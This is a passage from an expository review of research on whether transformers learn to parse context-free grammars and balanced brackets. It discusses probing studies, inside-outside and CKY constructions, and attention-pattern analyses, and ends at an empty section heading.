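These probes don't explain how a network could learn the constituents. When the tree varies, a learner has to infer which neighbouring symbols are siblings. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) shows that correlations between the root and short stretches of leaves can be enough to do so.

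This study extends the Random Hierarchy Model to trees of varying shape. Each level has $v$ symbols, and each hidden symbol has $m_2$ rules that produce a pair and $m_3$ rules that produce a triple. No two symbols produce the same pair or triple, but the leaves $a\,b\,c$ may still be either one triple or a pair followed by the first symbol of another pair or triple. The networks learn to predict the root symbol from the whole string rather than to predict the next token.

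Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns the rules from the bottom up:

1. For every pair of neighbouring symbols, it measures how the pair's presence varies with the root, averaged over all positions. If the vocabulary is large, true siblings stand out, because accidental neighbours have much weaker correlations with the root.
2. As in Cagnetta and Wyart's account, it groups the pairs that vary in the same way, and each group becomes a hidden symbol.
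3. It does the same for triples, after subtracting the part of their correlation that comes from the pairs inside them.
4. It marks every place where a hidden symbol could fit, including many wrong ones, and repeats the procedure one level higher. The wrong candidates do little harm because they too have only weak correlations with the root.

For trees with $L$ rounds of branching, in which a symbol produces a pair with probability $p_2$, the algorithm needs roughly

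$$P^* \approx \left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}$$

strings. With $v = 16$, $m_2 = 4$, $m_3 = 64$, $p_2 = 1/2$ and three rounds, this is about a million, up to a constant factor. The requirement grows only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules.

Parley and colleagues conjectured that deep networks learn in a similar way, and tested the formula on convolutional networks and transformers. With $m_2 = 1$ and $m_3 = v$, the formula grows as $v^2$. When they divided the number of training strings by $v^2$, the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided for each architecture. With three rounds of branching, transformers needed much more data than a network built around the possible constituents, but the amount needed grew similarly with $v$.

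These curves are indirect evidence about the mechanism, since another method with the same data requirement would produce them too. Parley and colleagues have not proved that gradient descent follows the steps of their algorithm. For next-token prediction, they expect correlations between the last leaf and earlier pairs and triples to replace correlations with the root, and they expect longer-range correlations to become usable as the amount of data grows.

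### Subgrammars learned in parallel

The algorithm of Parley and colleagues finishes one level before it starts the next. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this order. The paper divides a grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of a hidden symbol and everything it can produce, and tracks a small next-token transformer's error on each during training.

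The errors on the parts add up to the error on the whole. If $P$ is the true distribution of strings, $Q$ is the model's, and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the subgrammars directly below the root, then

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} D(P \,\|\, Q)_{A_i}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and each term on the right measures only the error on leaves that come from $A_i$, averaged over the contexts in which $A_i$ occurs. Any fixed symbols that the root's rules insert between subgrammars have their own terms. The formula holds because a next-token model's log-probability for a string is a sum over its symbols. The same division applies within each subgrammar.

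In the experiments, the errors on all the subgrammars fell together. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models learn subgrammars in parallel, and contrast this with the distinct stages that Cagnetta and Wyart found. They point out that Cagnetta and Wyart's models predict only the last leaf, from trees without recursion. But Cagnetta and Acevedo's model predicts every leaf, and its loss also falls in stages, so the difference in the task can't fully explain the difference in results.

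The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In one of the main examples, the root always produces the same three subgrammars side by side, and a model could learn all three together while learning each from the bottom up. In another example, the subgrammars are nested, so the error on the outer one includes the error on the inner one. The two error curves will therefore tend to fall together even if the model has improved only on the inner subgrammar.

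Allen-Zhu and Li's probes separate the levels more clearly. Between 2,500 and 25,000 training steps, the ordinary GPT's score rose by 33 points at level 3, 16 at level 2 and 6 at level 1. Lower ancestors became readable sooner, but scores for higher ones began to improve long before scores for the lower ones stopped improving.

Schulz and colleagues prove that a model will learn subgrammars in parallel if a training step that improves its performance on one never worsens its performance on another. They believe that their small models meet this condition but have not tested it. The order of training can also affect the representations. When two-layer models trained first on one subgrammar and then on the full grammar, their attention layers were more similar to one another. For strings of the full grammar, the average similarity was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for models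 trained on the full grammar throughout, while similarity between the feed-forward layers was slightly lower.

A low average error can also hide a failure on deep trees. Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on nested parentheses and tested it on contexts that were longer or more deeply nested than usual, chosen so that the correct probabilities for the next symbol were always the same. The error stayed low when the context grew longer at the same depth, but it increased as the nesting got deeper. Deeply nested strings are rare in the training data, so they hardly affect the loss. The main grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li stop at level 6, so high probe scores on them don't show what a model would do with a deeper tree.

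## Masked-word models and the parsing of an English grammar

While Allen-Zhu and Li designed artificial grammars to be hard to parse, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) estimated a grammar from English sentences in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* They asked whether a model that learns to restore masked words also computes how likely each stretch of a sentence is to be a constituent.

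They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with syntax trees, to estimate a probabilistic context-free grammar with about 1,600 hidden symbols. Each rule has a probability and replaces a hidden symbol with two others or with a word. Sentences sampled from the grammar have roughly English syntax but make little sense, because the choice of a word depends only on the hidden symbol directly above it. A probe on an ordinary language model might use meaning to guess the tree, which a probe on a model trained on these sentences can't do.

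### Inside and outside probabilities

The phrase "filmed tourists with phones" has two trees. Either the tourists had phones, or someone used phones to film them. A small grammar for it could have these rules:

- A verb phrase (VP) becomes V NP with probability 0.7 or VP PP with probability 0.3.
- A noun phrase (NP) becomes NP PP with probability 0.2 or one of eight nouns with probability 0.1 each.
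- A prepositional phrase (PP) always becomes P NP, V always becomes "filmed" and P always becomes "with".

The inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the probability that hidden symbol $A$ produces exactly words $i$ to $j$. For spans of more than one word, it sums over all rules and all places to divide the span:

$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A \to BC)\, \alpha(B,i,k)\, \alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

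The phrase "with phones" has an inside probability of 0.1 as a PP. "Filmed tourists" has $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ as a VP, and "tourists with phones" has $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.002$ as an NP. "Filmed tourists with phones" can divide into V and NP, which contributes $0.7 \times 0.002 = 0.0014$, or into VP and PP, which contributes $0.3 \times 0.07 \times 0.1 = 0.0021$. These add up to an inside probability of 0.0035.

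The outside probability $\beta(A,i,j)$ is the probability that the root produces everything except words $i$ to $j$, with $A$ in their place. It is 0.7 for an NP over "tourists with phones". Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives 0.0014, and dividing by the sentence's probability, 0.0035, gives a 0.4 probability that this span is a constituent. The same steps give 0.6 for "filmed tourists" and 1 for "with phones", which is a constituent in both trees.

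The inside-outside algorithm computes all the inside probabilities from the shortest span to the longest, then all the outside probabilities in the opposite order. (Belief propagation does the same job when the shape of the tree is known.) The probability of word $w$ at a masked position $i$ is then

$$P(w \mid \text{the rest}) \propto \sum_A \beta(A,i,i)\, P(A \to w)$$

The outside probabilities account for every possible tree, weighted by its probability. Zhao and colleagues prove that predictions based on them reach the lowest possible masked-word loss on text from the grammar. As with the filtered trees, a well-trained model should therefore come close to these probabilities, however it computes them.

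### A transformer that runs the algorithm

Zhao and colleagues designed a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm on sentences of up to $L$ words in $2L - 1$ layers. Layer 1 computes the inside probabilities of two-word spans, layer 2 those of three-word spans, and so on up to layer $L-1$. Layer $L$ prepares the outside pass. The remaining layers compute outside probabilities, from spans of $L-1$ words down to single words.

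Each position stores the probabilities of the spans that start or end there. In the four-word example, the position of "filmed" holds the values for "filmed" and "filmed tourists" before layer 3. The position of "phones" holds those for "with phones" and "tourists with phones". A head assigned to VP connects only these two positions. Its query matrix contains the rule probabilities, so the score between the two positions is 0.0035.

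In this design, the attention weight is the inside probability. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero.

A second version uses the distance between positions and needs only one head per hidden symbol. Each position attends to every point where a span could split, and the head adds up the results. For a 25-word sentence, the average length in the treebank, the full grammar still requires 1,600 heads per layer and about 80,000 numbers per hidden state.

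Two approximations reduce this. The first computes span probabilities for only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols, plus 45 symbols that produce single words. The second replaces the 20 phrase probabilities for each span with 15 weighted sums, chosen separately for each span length.

| Design, for 25 words | Heads per layer | Numbers per hidden state | Layers | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
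| Full grammar | 1,600 | about 80,000 | 49 | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 20 phrase symbols | 20 | 1,275 | 51 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 15 weighted sums | 15 | 1,275 | 51 | 71.3 | 55.5 |

F1 combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of true constituents found, and is averaged here over treebank sentences. A tree that always splits off the first word scores below 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about a masked word, and a value of 50.8 is equivalent to choosing among about 51 equally likely words.

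The smaller BERT has 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per hidden state, so the reduced design is fairly close to it in those respects. But the smaller BERT has only 12 layers, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to reduce the number of layers to that few.

### Recovering the tree

To find out what models learn in training, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 10 million sentences sampled from the grammar. For each word, a probe predicted how many levels separate the lowest ancestor the word shares with the next word from the lowest ancestor it shares with the previous word. These differences are enough to build a tree.

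On new sampled sentences, a linear probe of the 12-layer, 12-head model reached an F1 of 71.3, and a small nonlinear probe reached 73.7. The exact inside-outside algorithm reached only 81.6, because the grammar often allows several plausible trees. The nonlinear probe, trained on sampled sentences, still scored 67.0 on real treebank sentences.

The same probes scored below 41 on the vectors that enter the first layer. That baseline is too easy to beat because each vector describes only one word. A nonlinear probe that received the input vectors of a word and its two neighbours scored 62.7, so adjacent words are enough to predict much of the tree. F1 also counts short and long constituents equally, and most are short.

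Zhao and colleagues also gave every word an arbitrary label and trained the probes to predict it. Between the input and layer 9, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 80.1% of words on the tree, but fell from 75.8% to 59.5% on the arbitrary labels. The gain on the tree therefore isn't just due to the probe being able to learn any labels from later layers.

With linear probes, F1 rose to at least 60 after the first layer in nearly all the models and levelled off around the third or fourth layer. A three-layer model did almost as well as the 12-layer one, scoring 72.6 with the nonlinear probe. Neither result fits a design in which each layer handles one span length.

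### Recovering span probabilities

Another probe received the final hidden states at both ends of a span and predicted the probability that the span is a constituent. (The target was the value for the span's most probable hidden symbol, relative to the highest value in the sentence.) For comparison, the researchers also trained it to predict a random number assigned to each pair of end words. The correlations on treebank sentences were:

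| Words in span | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe, random numbers | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Nonlinear probe, random numbers | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Recovering probabilities is in principle stronger evidence than recovering the best tree. If the rule NP → NP PP in the small grammar had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the best tree for "filmed tourists with phones" would stay the same, but the probability that "tourists with phones" is a constituent would fall from 0.4 to 0.06. A model that stored only the best tree would lose this difference, which inside-outside needs to weight the alternatives.

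The correlations are less decisive because most spans have probabilities close to zero. The nonlinear probe ranked spans much less accurately than the table suggests, with rank correlations of 0.71 for spans of two words and 0.43 for spans of ten. Zhao and colleagues explain that the probe mainly identifies the few spans with high probabilities. A probe that recovered only the best tree would identify many of the same spans. Testing only spans with intermediate probabilities, such as 0.4, would better show whether the probe recovers span probabilities or only the best tree.

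The evidence is also weaker for long spans. For spans of ten words, the nonlinear probe did only slightly better on the true probabilities than on random numbers, and the linear probe did worse. DeBERTa similarly had trouble with ancestors high in the tree in Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar.

Attention in the trained models generally reached further in later layers, as in the construction. But heads in the same layer covered very different distances, which the construction does not predict. Parley and colleagues cite this work as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm. Zhao and colleagues say more cautiously that the models may use a very different mechanism that happens to leave the span probabilities in the hidden states.

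### Transformers trained to imitate a parser

The CKY algorithm fills in a similar table of spans but keeps only the most probable tree. In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) trained transformers to output the tree directly by labeling each span or marking it as not a constituent.

On the English treebank, this approach reached an F1 of 95.6, compared with 95.5 for a similar parser that runs a form of CKY on top of a transformer, and it was about twice as fast. But the treebank's correct trees are human annotations, which need not be the most probable trees under any grammar, so a model can predict them without doing anything like CKY.

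Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore generated random grammars with 20 hidden symbols and used CKY to find the best tree for each sentence. They measured ambiguity as the average of $-\log P(\text{tree} \mid \text{sentence})$.

| Rules in the grammar | 100 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| F1, standard transformer | 98.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| F1, best modified transformer | 99.1 | 91.1 | 81.8 |

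The modified version uses the same weights in every layer and computes the tree from the gradients of a learned score. The researchers added training sentences until performance stopped improving at about 200,000, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the decline. Near-ties between trees don't explain it either, because in the most ambiguous grammar the standard transformer's trees had a log-probability 0.45 lower per rule than the best trees, a factor of about 0.64 in probability for each rule.

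The decline is good evidence that these models did not learn CKY. It is weaker evidence against approximate inside-outside computation, because the best tree can change abruptly when two trees have similar probabilities, while span probabilities change gradually. A model with slightly wrong probabilities could predict masked words well and still often produce the wrong tree. Khalighinejad and colleagues did find that pretraining on sentences from the random grammars helped modestly.

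### Depth and ambiguity

A failure to learn an algorithm could also mean that the network is too small to run it. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, studied what transformers need for a simpler task, deciding whether a grammar can produce a given string. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every context-free grammar and string length. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by adding layers as sentences get longer.

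Jerad and colleagues instead repeat the same layers and append blank symbols as working space. For a string of $N$ symbols, their construction for general grammars needs on the order of $\log N$ repetitions and $N^6$ blanks. It needs few repetitions because any tree can be cut at a point that leaves pieces of at most half its size. It needs the blanks because the algorithm considers every pair of nested spans and every span between them.

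If each string has at most one tree, $\log^2 N$ repetitions and $N^3$ blanks are enough. For 25 words, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of blanks from 244 million to about 16,000. These figures are for particular constructions, and others may need less. Still, they suggest why ambiguity makes parsing hard for a transformer.

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, limit the depth of the tree instead. For a grammar with $d$ rounds of branching, they construct a next-token model with $d$ transformer layers followed by $5d + 7$ feed-forward layers. The number of layers therefore depends on the depth of the tree, while sentence length can grow exponentially with $d$.

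This saving requires wider layers, because each layer has a separate attention head for every possible tree shape. Three rounds in which each symbol produces either two or three others already give 1,872 shapes, according to Parley (2026), *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight for something as complex as the Penn Treebank.

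Their theorem also requires all the rules for a given symbol to have the same length, so it doesn't directly cover Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar, where the lengths vary. The theorem guarantees only that the model gives almost no probability to impossible next words. It doesn't guarantee the right probabilities for the possible ones, which the inside-outside algorithm computes.

### What training finds

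Jerad and colleagues' experiments show that training can fall short of what a network can express. They prove that a transformer with about $\log N$ repetitions and no blanks can evaluate true-or-false formulas written with each operator after its arguments. When they trained these transformers on the task, the best of five runs reached 75% accuracy, compared with 67% for a transformer of fixed depth.

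Parley tracked GPT-2-style models as they trained on the varying trees that Parley and colleagues had introduced. The models predicted only the last symbol of each string. Their loss fell in stages, and Parley could calculate the loss at each stage from the grammar by assuming that the model had inferred certain hidden symbols. Early in training, the models used the last two or three symbols and only the first few layers of the network. Later, the ancestors nearest the root appeared in the middle layers, and the second half of the network refined the prediction.

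This is the order of an inside pass followed by an outside pass. In the filtered-tree model, which had only one layer for each round of branching, the root became readable only at the end. A network that first summarizes the context and then predicts from the summary would show a similar order, however it computed the summary. The calculated losses are more specific because they indicate which hidden symbols the predictions draw on at each stage, but not how the model computes them.

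## Balanced brackets: accurate models whose attention shows no tree

Zhao and colleagues designed a transformer that runs a known parsing algorithm, but their trained models resembled it only in part. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a wider gap with a much simpler grammar, balanced brackets. Earlier work had found an attention pattern that follows the tree of a bracket string and had shown how a transformer could use it. Wen and colleagues proved that a model can do without this pattern, and most of the models they trained lacked it.

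### Brackets and stacks

In a balanced string, every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and pairs may nest but not cross. With round and curly brackets, { } is balanced and { ( } ) is not. Each pair and its contents form a constituent, so the string has a tree. The tree is never ambiguous, unlike those of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, but a model that processes the string from left to right still has to track which constituents are open.

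A simple parser does this with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and when it reaches a closing bracket, it removes the top one. Whatever is then on top determines which closing bracket may come next. The depth at a position is the number of brackets on the stack. For the unfinished string {, the parser goes through these steps:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
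| Bracket | { | ( | ) | ( | ) |
| Stack afterwards | { | { ( | { | { ( | { |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stack-like attention goes to position | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, each position attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. This is the pattern a stack would suggest, since that bracket is the one on top.

Mathematicians call the set of all balanced strings a Dyck language. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) studies the version with a maximum nesting depth, because clauses in natural language rarely nest more than three deep. The maximum also makes the task easier for a transformer, since it limits the number of possible stacks of unclosed brackets.

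### The stack-like pattern in earlier work

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer models with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. They called a model's attention compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket they checked, at least one second-layer head gave its highest weight to the bracket on top of the stack. Models that received a starting symbol before each string were fully compatible at the training lengths. With two bracket types, these models predicted all the possible next brackets correctly throughout 93% of strings with 76–100 symbols and 59% of strings with 102–126 symbols.

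Models without the starting symbol were also nearly perfect at the training lengths, but with two bracket types they had almost no compatibility. So even in this experiment, accuracy did not require stack-like attention. But these models got only 15% of the strings with 76–100 symbols right, so stack-like attention may still mark the models that have really learned the rule.

Yao and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate these strings using such a pattern. As *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) explains, the first layer can attend equally to all brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The average at position $t$ is the depth divided by $t$. The feed-forward network then assigns a separate vector to each depth. The second layer uses these vectors to find the most recent opening bracket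 with the same depth as the current position. At position 5 in the table, the depth is 1, so the second layer finds the { at position 1.

### Why matched pairs have to cancel

Inserting a matched pair of brackets after the { in the table does not change which closing bracket may come next. A model that predicts correctly at every length must therefore ignore any number of such pairs. Wen and colleagues worked out what this requires of the second layer's attention.

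Let $y$ be the closing bracket at the current position, $o$ an earlier opening bracket and $c$ its partner. Before the softmax divides by the total, $o$ contributes its value $v_o$ multiplied by $e^{k_o \cdot q_y}$, and $c$ contributes in the same way. The pair leaves no trace if

$$e^{k_o \cdot q_y}\, v_o + e^{k_c \cdot q_y}\, v_c = 0$$

The two values must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the two weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. The values don't depend on $y$, so the ratio can't either. For any two closing brackets $y$ and $y'$,

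$$(k_o - k_c) \cdot (q_y - q_{y'}) = 0$$

This is the balance condition. It fixes how attention divides between the two brackets of a pair, but not how it divides between different pairs.

In a small example, let every kind of pair at every depth have its own direction. Let $a$ be the direction for a curly pair at depth 1 and $b$ the one for a round pair at depth 2. An opening bracket has the value $+a$ or $+b$ and a closing bracket the value $-a$ or $-b$, while the starting symbol has the value zero. With equal attention to the starting symbol and all brackets, the string { gives

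$$\tfrac14 (a + b - b) = \tfrac14 a$$

and { gives $\tfrac16 a$. A normalization step rescales both to the same length, so the feed-forward network receives the same vector and can predict } in both cases.

The attention can also be uneven. Suppose opening brackets receive twice the weight of closing brackets and of the starting symbol, and closing brackets have the values $-2a$ and $-2b$. For {, the weights are then 2/6 on each opening bracket and 1/6 on the other two symbols. The output is

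$$\tfrac26 a + \tfrac26 b - \tfrac16 (2b) = \tfrac13 a$$

which becomes the same vector after rescaling. The attention map has changed, but the prediction has not.

If the values of a matched pair do not cancel, some long strings become hard to distinguish. Suppose attention is equal again, but the closing round bracket has a value of only $-\tfrac12 b$. After a { and 100 round pairs, the output points along $a + 50b$. If the first bracket is round instead, with direction $a'$, the output points along $a' + 50b$. After rescaling, these vectors are almost identical, although the open bracket must be closed by } in one string and by ) in the other. Wen and colleagues use this argument to prove that a model of the type they consider can be optimal at every length only if it meets the balance condition.

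### Uniform attention

If all keys and queries are zero, every position attends equally to all earlier ones, and both sides of the balance condition are zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers and no position vectors can generate bracket strings of any length, nested up to the maximum depth.

It does need the starting symbol. Without one, the strings "(" and "( (" would give the same average, although their depths differ. The starting symbol makes the first layer's output contain both the depth and the number 1, each divided by the number of symbols. Normalization removes this common factor, so the depth can be read from the result.

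Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with constant attention could learn their grammars. The bracket result adds a proof and shows where the model stores the tree when the attention matrix doesn't contain it. In the small example, the second layer's output after { ( { } is proportional to $a + b$, the sum of the directions for the two brackets that are still open. Each open bracket marks a constituent that contains the next symbol, so a probe could read the open part of the tree from this one vector, even though the attention map is flat.

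Wen and colleagues also trained models with the attention scores fixed at zero, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. This assumption simplifies the proof, and Wen and colleagues argue that it does not weaken their conclusion, because a richer first layer could only add solutions.

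However, the assumption also rules out a perfectly stack-like pattern. Take the strings `( ) { ( )` and `{ } ( ( )`. Both end in a closing round bracket at depth 1, so the query is the same. Both also contain a round and a curly opening bracket at depth 1, with the same keys. The curly one is on top of the stack in the first string and the round one is on top in the second, so the head can't favour the right bracket in both. The construction by Yao and colleagues avoids this problem by also using position to find the most recent bracket.

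The proof also assumes that the model normalizes the attention output before adding it to the old hidden state, whereas a standard GPT model adds first. Under uniform attention, a { followed by 100 matched pairs has a weight of only 1/202, so its contribution is almost negligible next to the old hidden state. Wen and colleagues say that the balance condition is still necessary in the standard design, by similar arguments, but generally no longer sufficient for strings of unlimited length.

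The version of the theorem for imperfect models is less useful than it sounds. It states that the trace of a matched pair, relative to the output for a short string without extra pairs, can be at most proportional to $1/N$ for strings of length $N$. But the loss has to be below

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^N \epsilon$$

where $k$ is the number of bracket types, $q$ is the probability of an opening bracket and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With two types, $q = 0.5$ and $N = 40$, this is less than $10^{-48}$, far below anything that ordinary training can reach. The bound is so strict because the proof has to cover even the rarest string. What trained models do is therefore a question for experiments.

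### Equally accurate models with different attention

In the main experiments, the models had two layers with one head each, and hidden states of 50 numbers. They trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested at most 4 deep. Wen and colleagues tested whether each model could predict a closing bracket from everything before it, and every model was right at least 97% of the time.

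Their second-layer attention maps differed between random starts and changed again when the models received position vectors. Wen and colleagues report that most were not stack-like, but they show example maps rather than a count. In models with a fixed minimal first layer, the maps also varied with the learning rate and with how that layer encoded type and depth. The lack of perfectly stack-like attention in these models follows from the assumption of a minimal first layer, so the models with an ordinary first layer are the better test.

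To measure the variation, Wen and colleagues gave two models the same string and added up the squared differences between their attention matrices:

$$\sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2$$

If both models put all the weight of one row on a single position, but not the same one, the row adds 2 to the total. The averages for models trained on two bracket types with a maximum depth of 4 were:

| Models | Length of test strings | Variation | Random matrices |
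|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with position vectors | 16 | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, without position vectors | 16 | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| Minimal first layer | 16 | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, modified design | 19 | 7.72 | 3.33 |
| Three layers, modified design | 19 | 24.06 | 3.33 |

All the figures are for the last layer. (The modified design has an extra residual connection, to match the theory more closely.)

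Wen and colleagues take the closeness of 2.20 to 2.85 as a sign that the models differ greatly. The comparison is hard to interpret on its own, because the random matrices spread their weight over many positions, and two spread-out rows can't differ by much. A total of 2.20 is about what complete disagreement in a single row would produce.

The larger figures are more convincing. For 19 brackets, two models that each always attended to a single position, different from the other's, would differ by just under 40. The three-layer models differed by 24 on average. On unfinished strings, the variation between ordinary two-layer models was 14.51 without position vectors and 11.92 with them. Some of these models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first.

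The first layers hardly varied. In the modified design, their average variation was between 0.05 and 0.23, and the first-layer maps of the three-layer models were close to uniform. Near-uniform attention would suit a layer that counts depth, as in the construction by Yao and colleagues. The low figure for models with a minimal first layer shows that variation isn't inevitable. Wen and colleagues suggest that the tighter constraints reduce the number of solutions training can reach.

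### Balance and longer strings

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, so they had not fully learned the rule. It is still possible that only stack-like models learn it fully.

The balance condition suggests a different explanation. Wen and colleagues measured how far each model with a minimal first layer was from cancelling matched pairs. Models with larger violations of the condition did worse on long strings. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss that grew if putting up to four nested pairs in front of a string changed the model's predictions for that string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

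This is some evidence that cancellation matters more than a stack-like map. But the penalty acts on the predictions, not the attention weights, so it trains the model directly to ignore extra pairs, and we would expect the improvement however the model achieved this. With unfinished strings, the link between violations and accuracy disappeared, although the penalty still helped.

### One weight matrix can belong to different functions

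Some researchers examine weight matrices instead of attention maps. Wen and colleagues prove that a single matrix can't identify what a transformer computes either.

They start with any transformer of $L$ layers and a somewhat wider one with $4L$ layers and random weights. With high probability, they can approximate the first transformer as closely as desired by setting some of the second one's weights to zero and leaving the rest as they are. This works because some subset of enough random numbers adds up to nearly any target. Two random layers approximate each original layer, and the remaining $2L$ layers pass their input on unchanged.

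The layers that pass their input on can be anywhere in the network. For any weight matrix, one can therefore prune the same random network in two ways that compute different functions but leave that matrix identical. A researcher who looked only at that matrix could not tell the two pruned networks apart.

The theorem shows that such networks exist, but it does not show that training tends to produce them. It also does not establish how much a researcher could learn by examining several matrices together.

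### Readable attention with no clear use

A readable attention pattern can be misleading too. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on a different task, outputting each symbol of a bracket string unchanged. This requires no information from other positions, because the residual connection already carries each symbol through the network.

A four-layer model copied the symbols with more than 96% accuracy. Its second layer attended to particular types of bracket, its third to closing brackets, and its fourth always avoided one bracket type. A one-layer model with more than 90% accuracy also seemed to attend only to closing brackets. Someone who saw these attention maps without knowing the task might conclude that the models were parsing.

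The examples show that a regular pattern need not reflect the task. They are weaker evidence that the model does not use the pattern, because Wen and colleagues infer this from the task and do not report changing the attention weights. In another four-layer model, some layers attended to closing brackets and others to the current position. Attending to the current position does help with copying, but the maps alone do not show which patterns are useful.

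### Stack-like attention under intervention

Some trained models do develop stack-like attention patterns. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also used two layers with one head each, but with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. At closing brackets, the second layer of their widest base models put between 98% and 99.7% of its attention weight on the top of the stack.

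They then tested whether the models needed to attend to that one position by blocking attention to it on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position. They also ran the model on an altered string and replaced its hidden states, one stage at a time, with those from the original string. Replacing the states before the second layer's attention restored almost none of the correct predictions, while replacing them after it restored all of the correct predictions.

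Probes were less reliable evidence. They could recover the depth and the distance between brackets in the tree from the hidden states, but removing the directions the probes had found barely changed the predictions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these directions aren't necessary for the predictions. However, when they changed the queries and keys, they found that the same directions help compute where the second layer attends.

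The difference from the models of Wen and colleagues may come partly from the number of bracket types. The design with uniform attention needs a separate direction for each type at each depth. Two types and a depth of 4 require 8 directions, which fit easily into 50 numbers. Twenty types and a depth of 10 require 200, but the hidden states in the models of Sharma and colleagues had between 16 and 64 numbers. A stack-like head needs to pass on only the type of one bracket. But limited space can't be the whole explanation, because the models of Ebrahimi and colleagues had 256 numbers per hidden state and only two bracket types, and they still developed a stack-like head.

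Models trained in similar ways can reach different solutions. Sharma and colleagues call the stack-like pattern stable across random starts, but also refer to multiple solutions in their bracket models. In a related test, models had to match a verb to its subject in sentences made from a template. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models trained from different random starts, so the fourth must have had another way to find the answer.

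Models with the same training accuracy may have learned different rules. *Patterning* (2026) describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which transformers had to decide whether a string of round brackets was balanced. No training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ) ) ( (. A model could therefore succeed in training either by checking nesting or by comparing the two totals. Independently trained models fell into two groups, one for each rule, in proportions that depended on architecture, regularization and random initialization.

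### Explaining a whole model

Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component at a time. They do not claim that readable patterns never arise, so the blocks in the attention maps on filtered trees are compatible with their result. They also say that their result doesn't contradict work that traces a computation through an entire model.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues attempted this for small next-token models in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). Their method rewrites all of a transformer's computations as a program in a simple language. It then removes the parts that make little difference to the predictions and, where possible, replaces learned operations with standard ones. They count a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the model's at every trained position.

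The method often produced short programs for models that also worked on strings longer than those they had trained on. One of these programs counts brackets in Dyck languages of limited depth. The method did not succeed on models that failed on longer strings, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms. Their method connects attention to the values it carries and to the final prediction, so it can also describe a model with uniform attention.

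Even an explanation that reproduces the model's behaviour may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks, several sets of components could each reproduce the output perfectly, and that one set could have several valid interpretations. Conclusions can also depend on the intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions than replacing their activity with resampled values.

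## Attention heads and syntax in models of natural language

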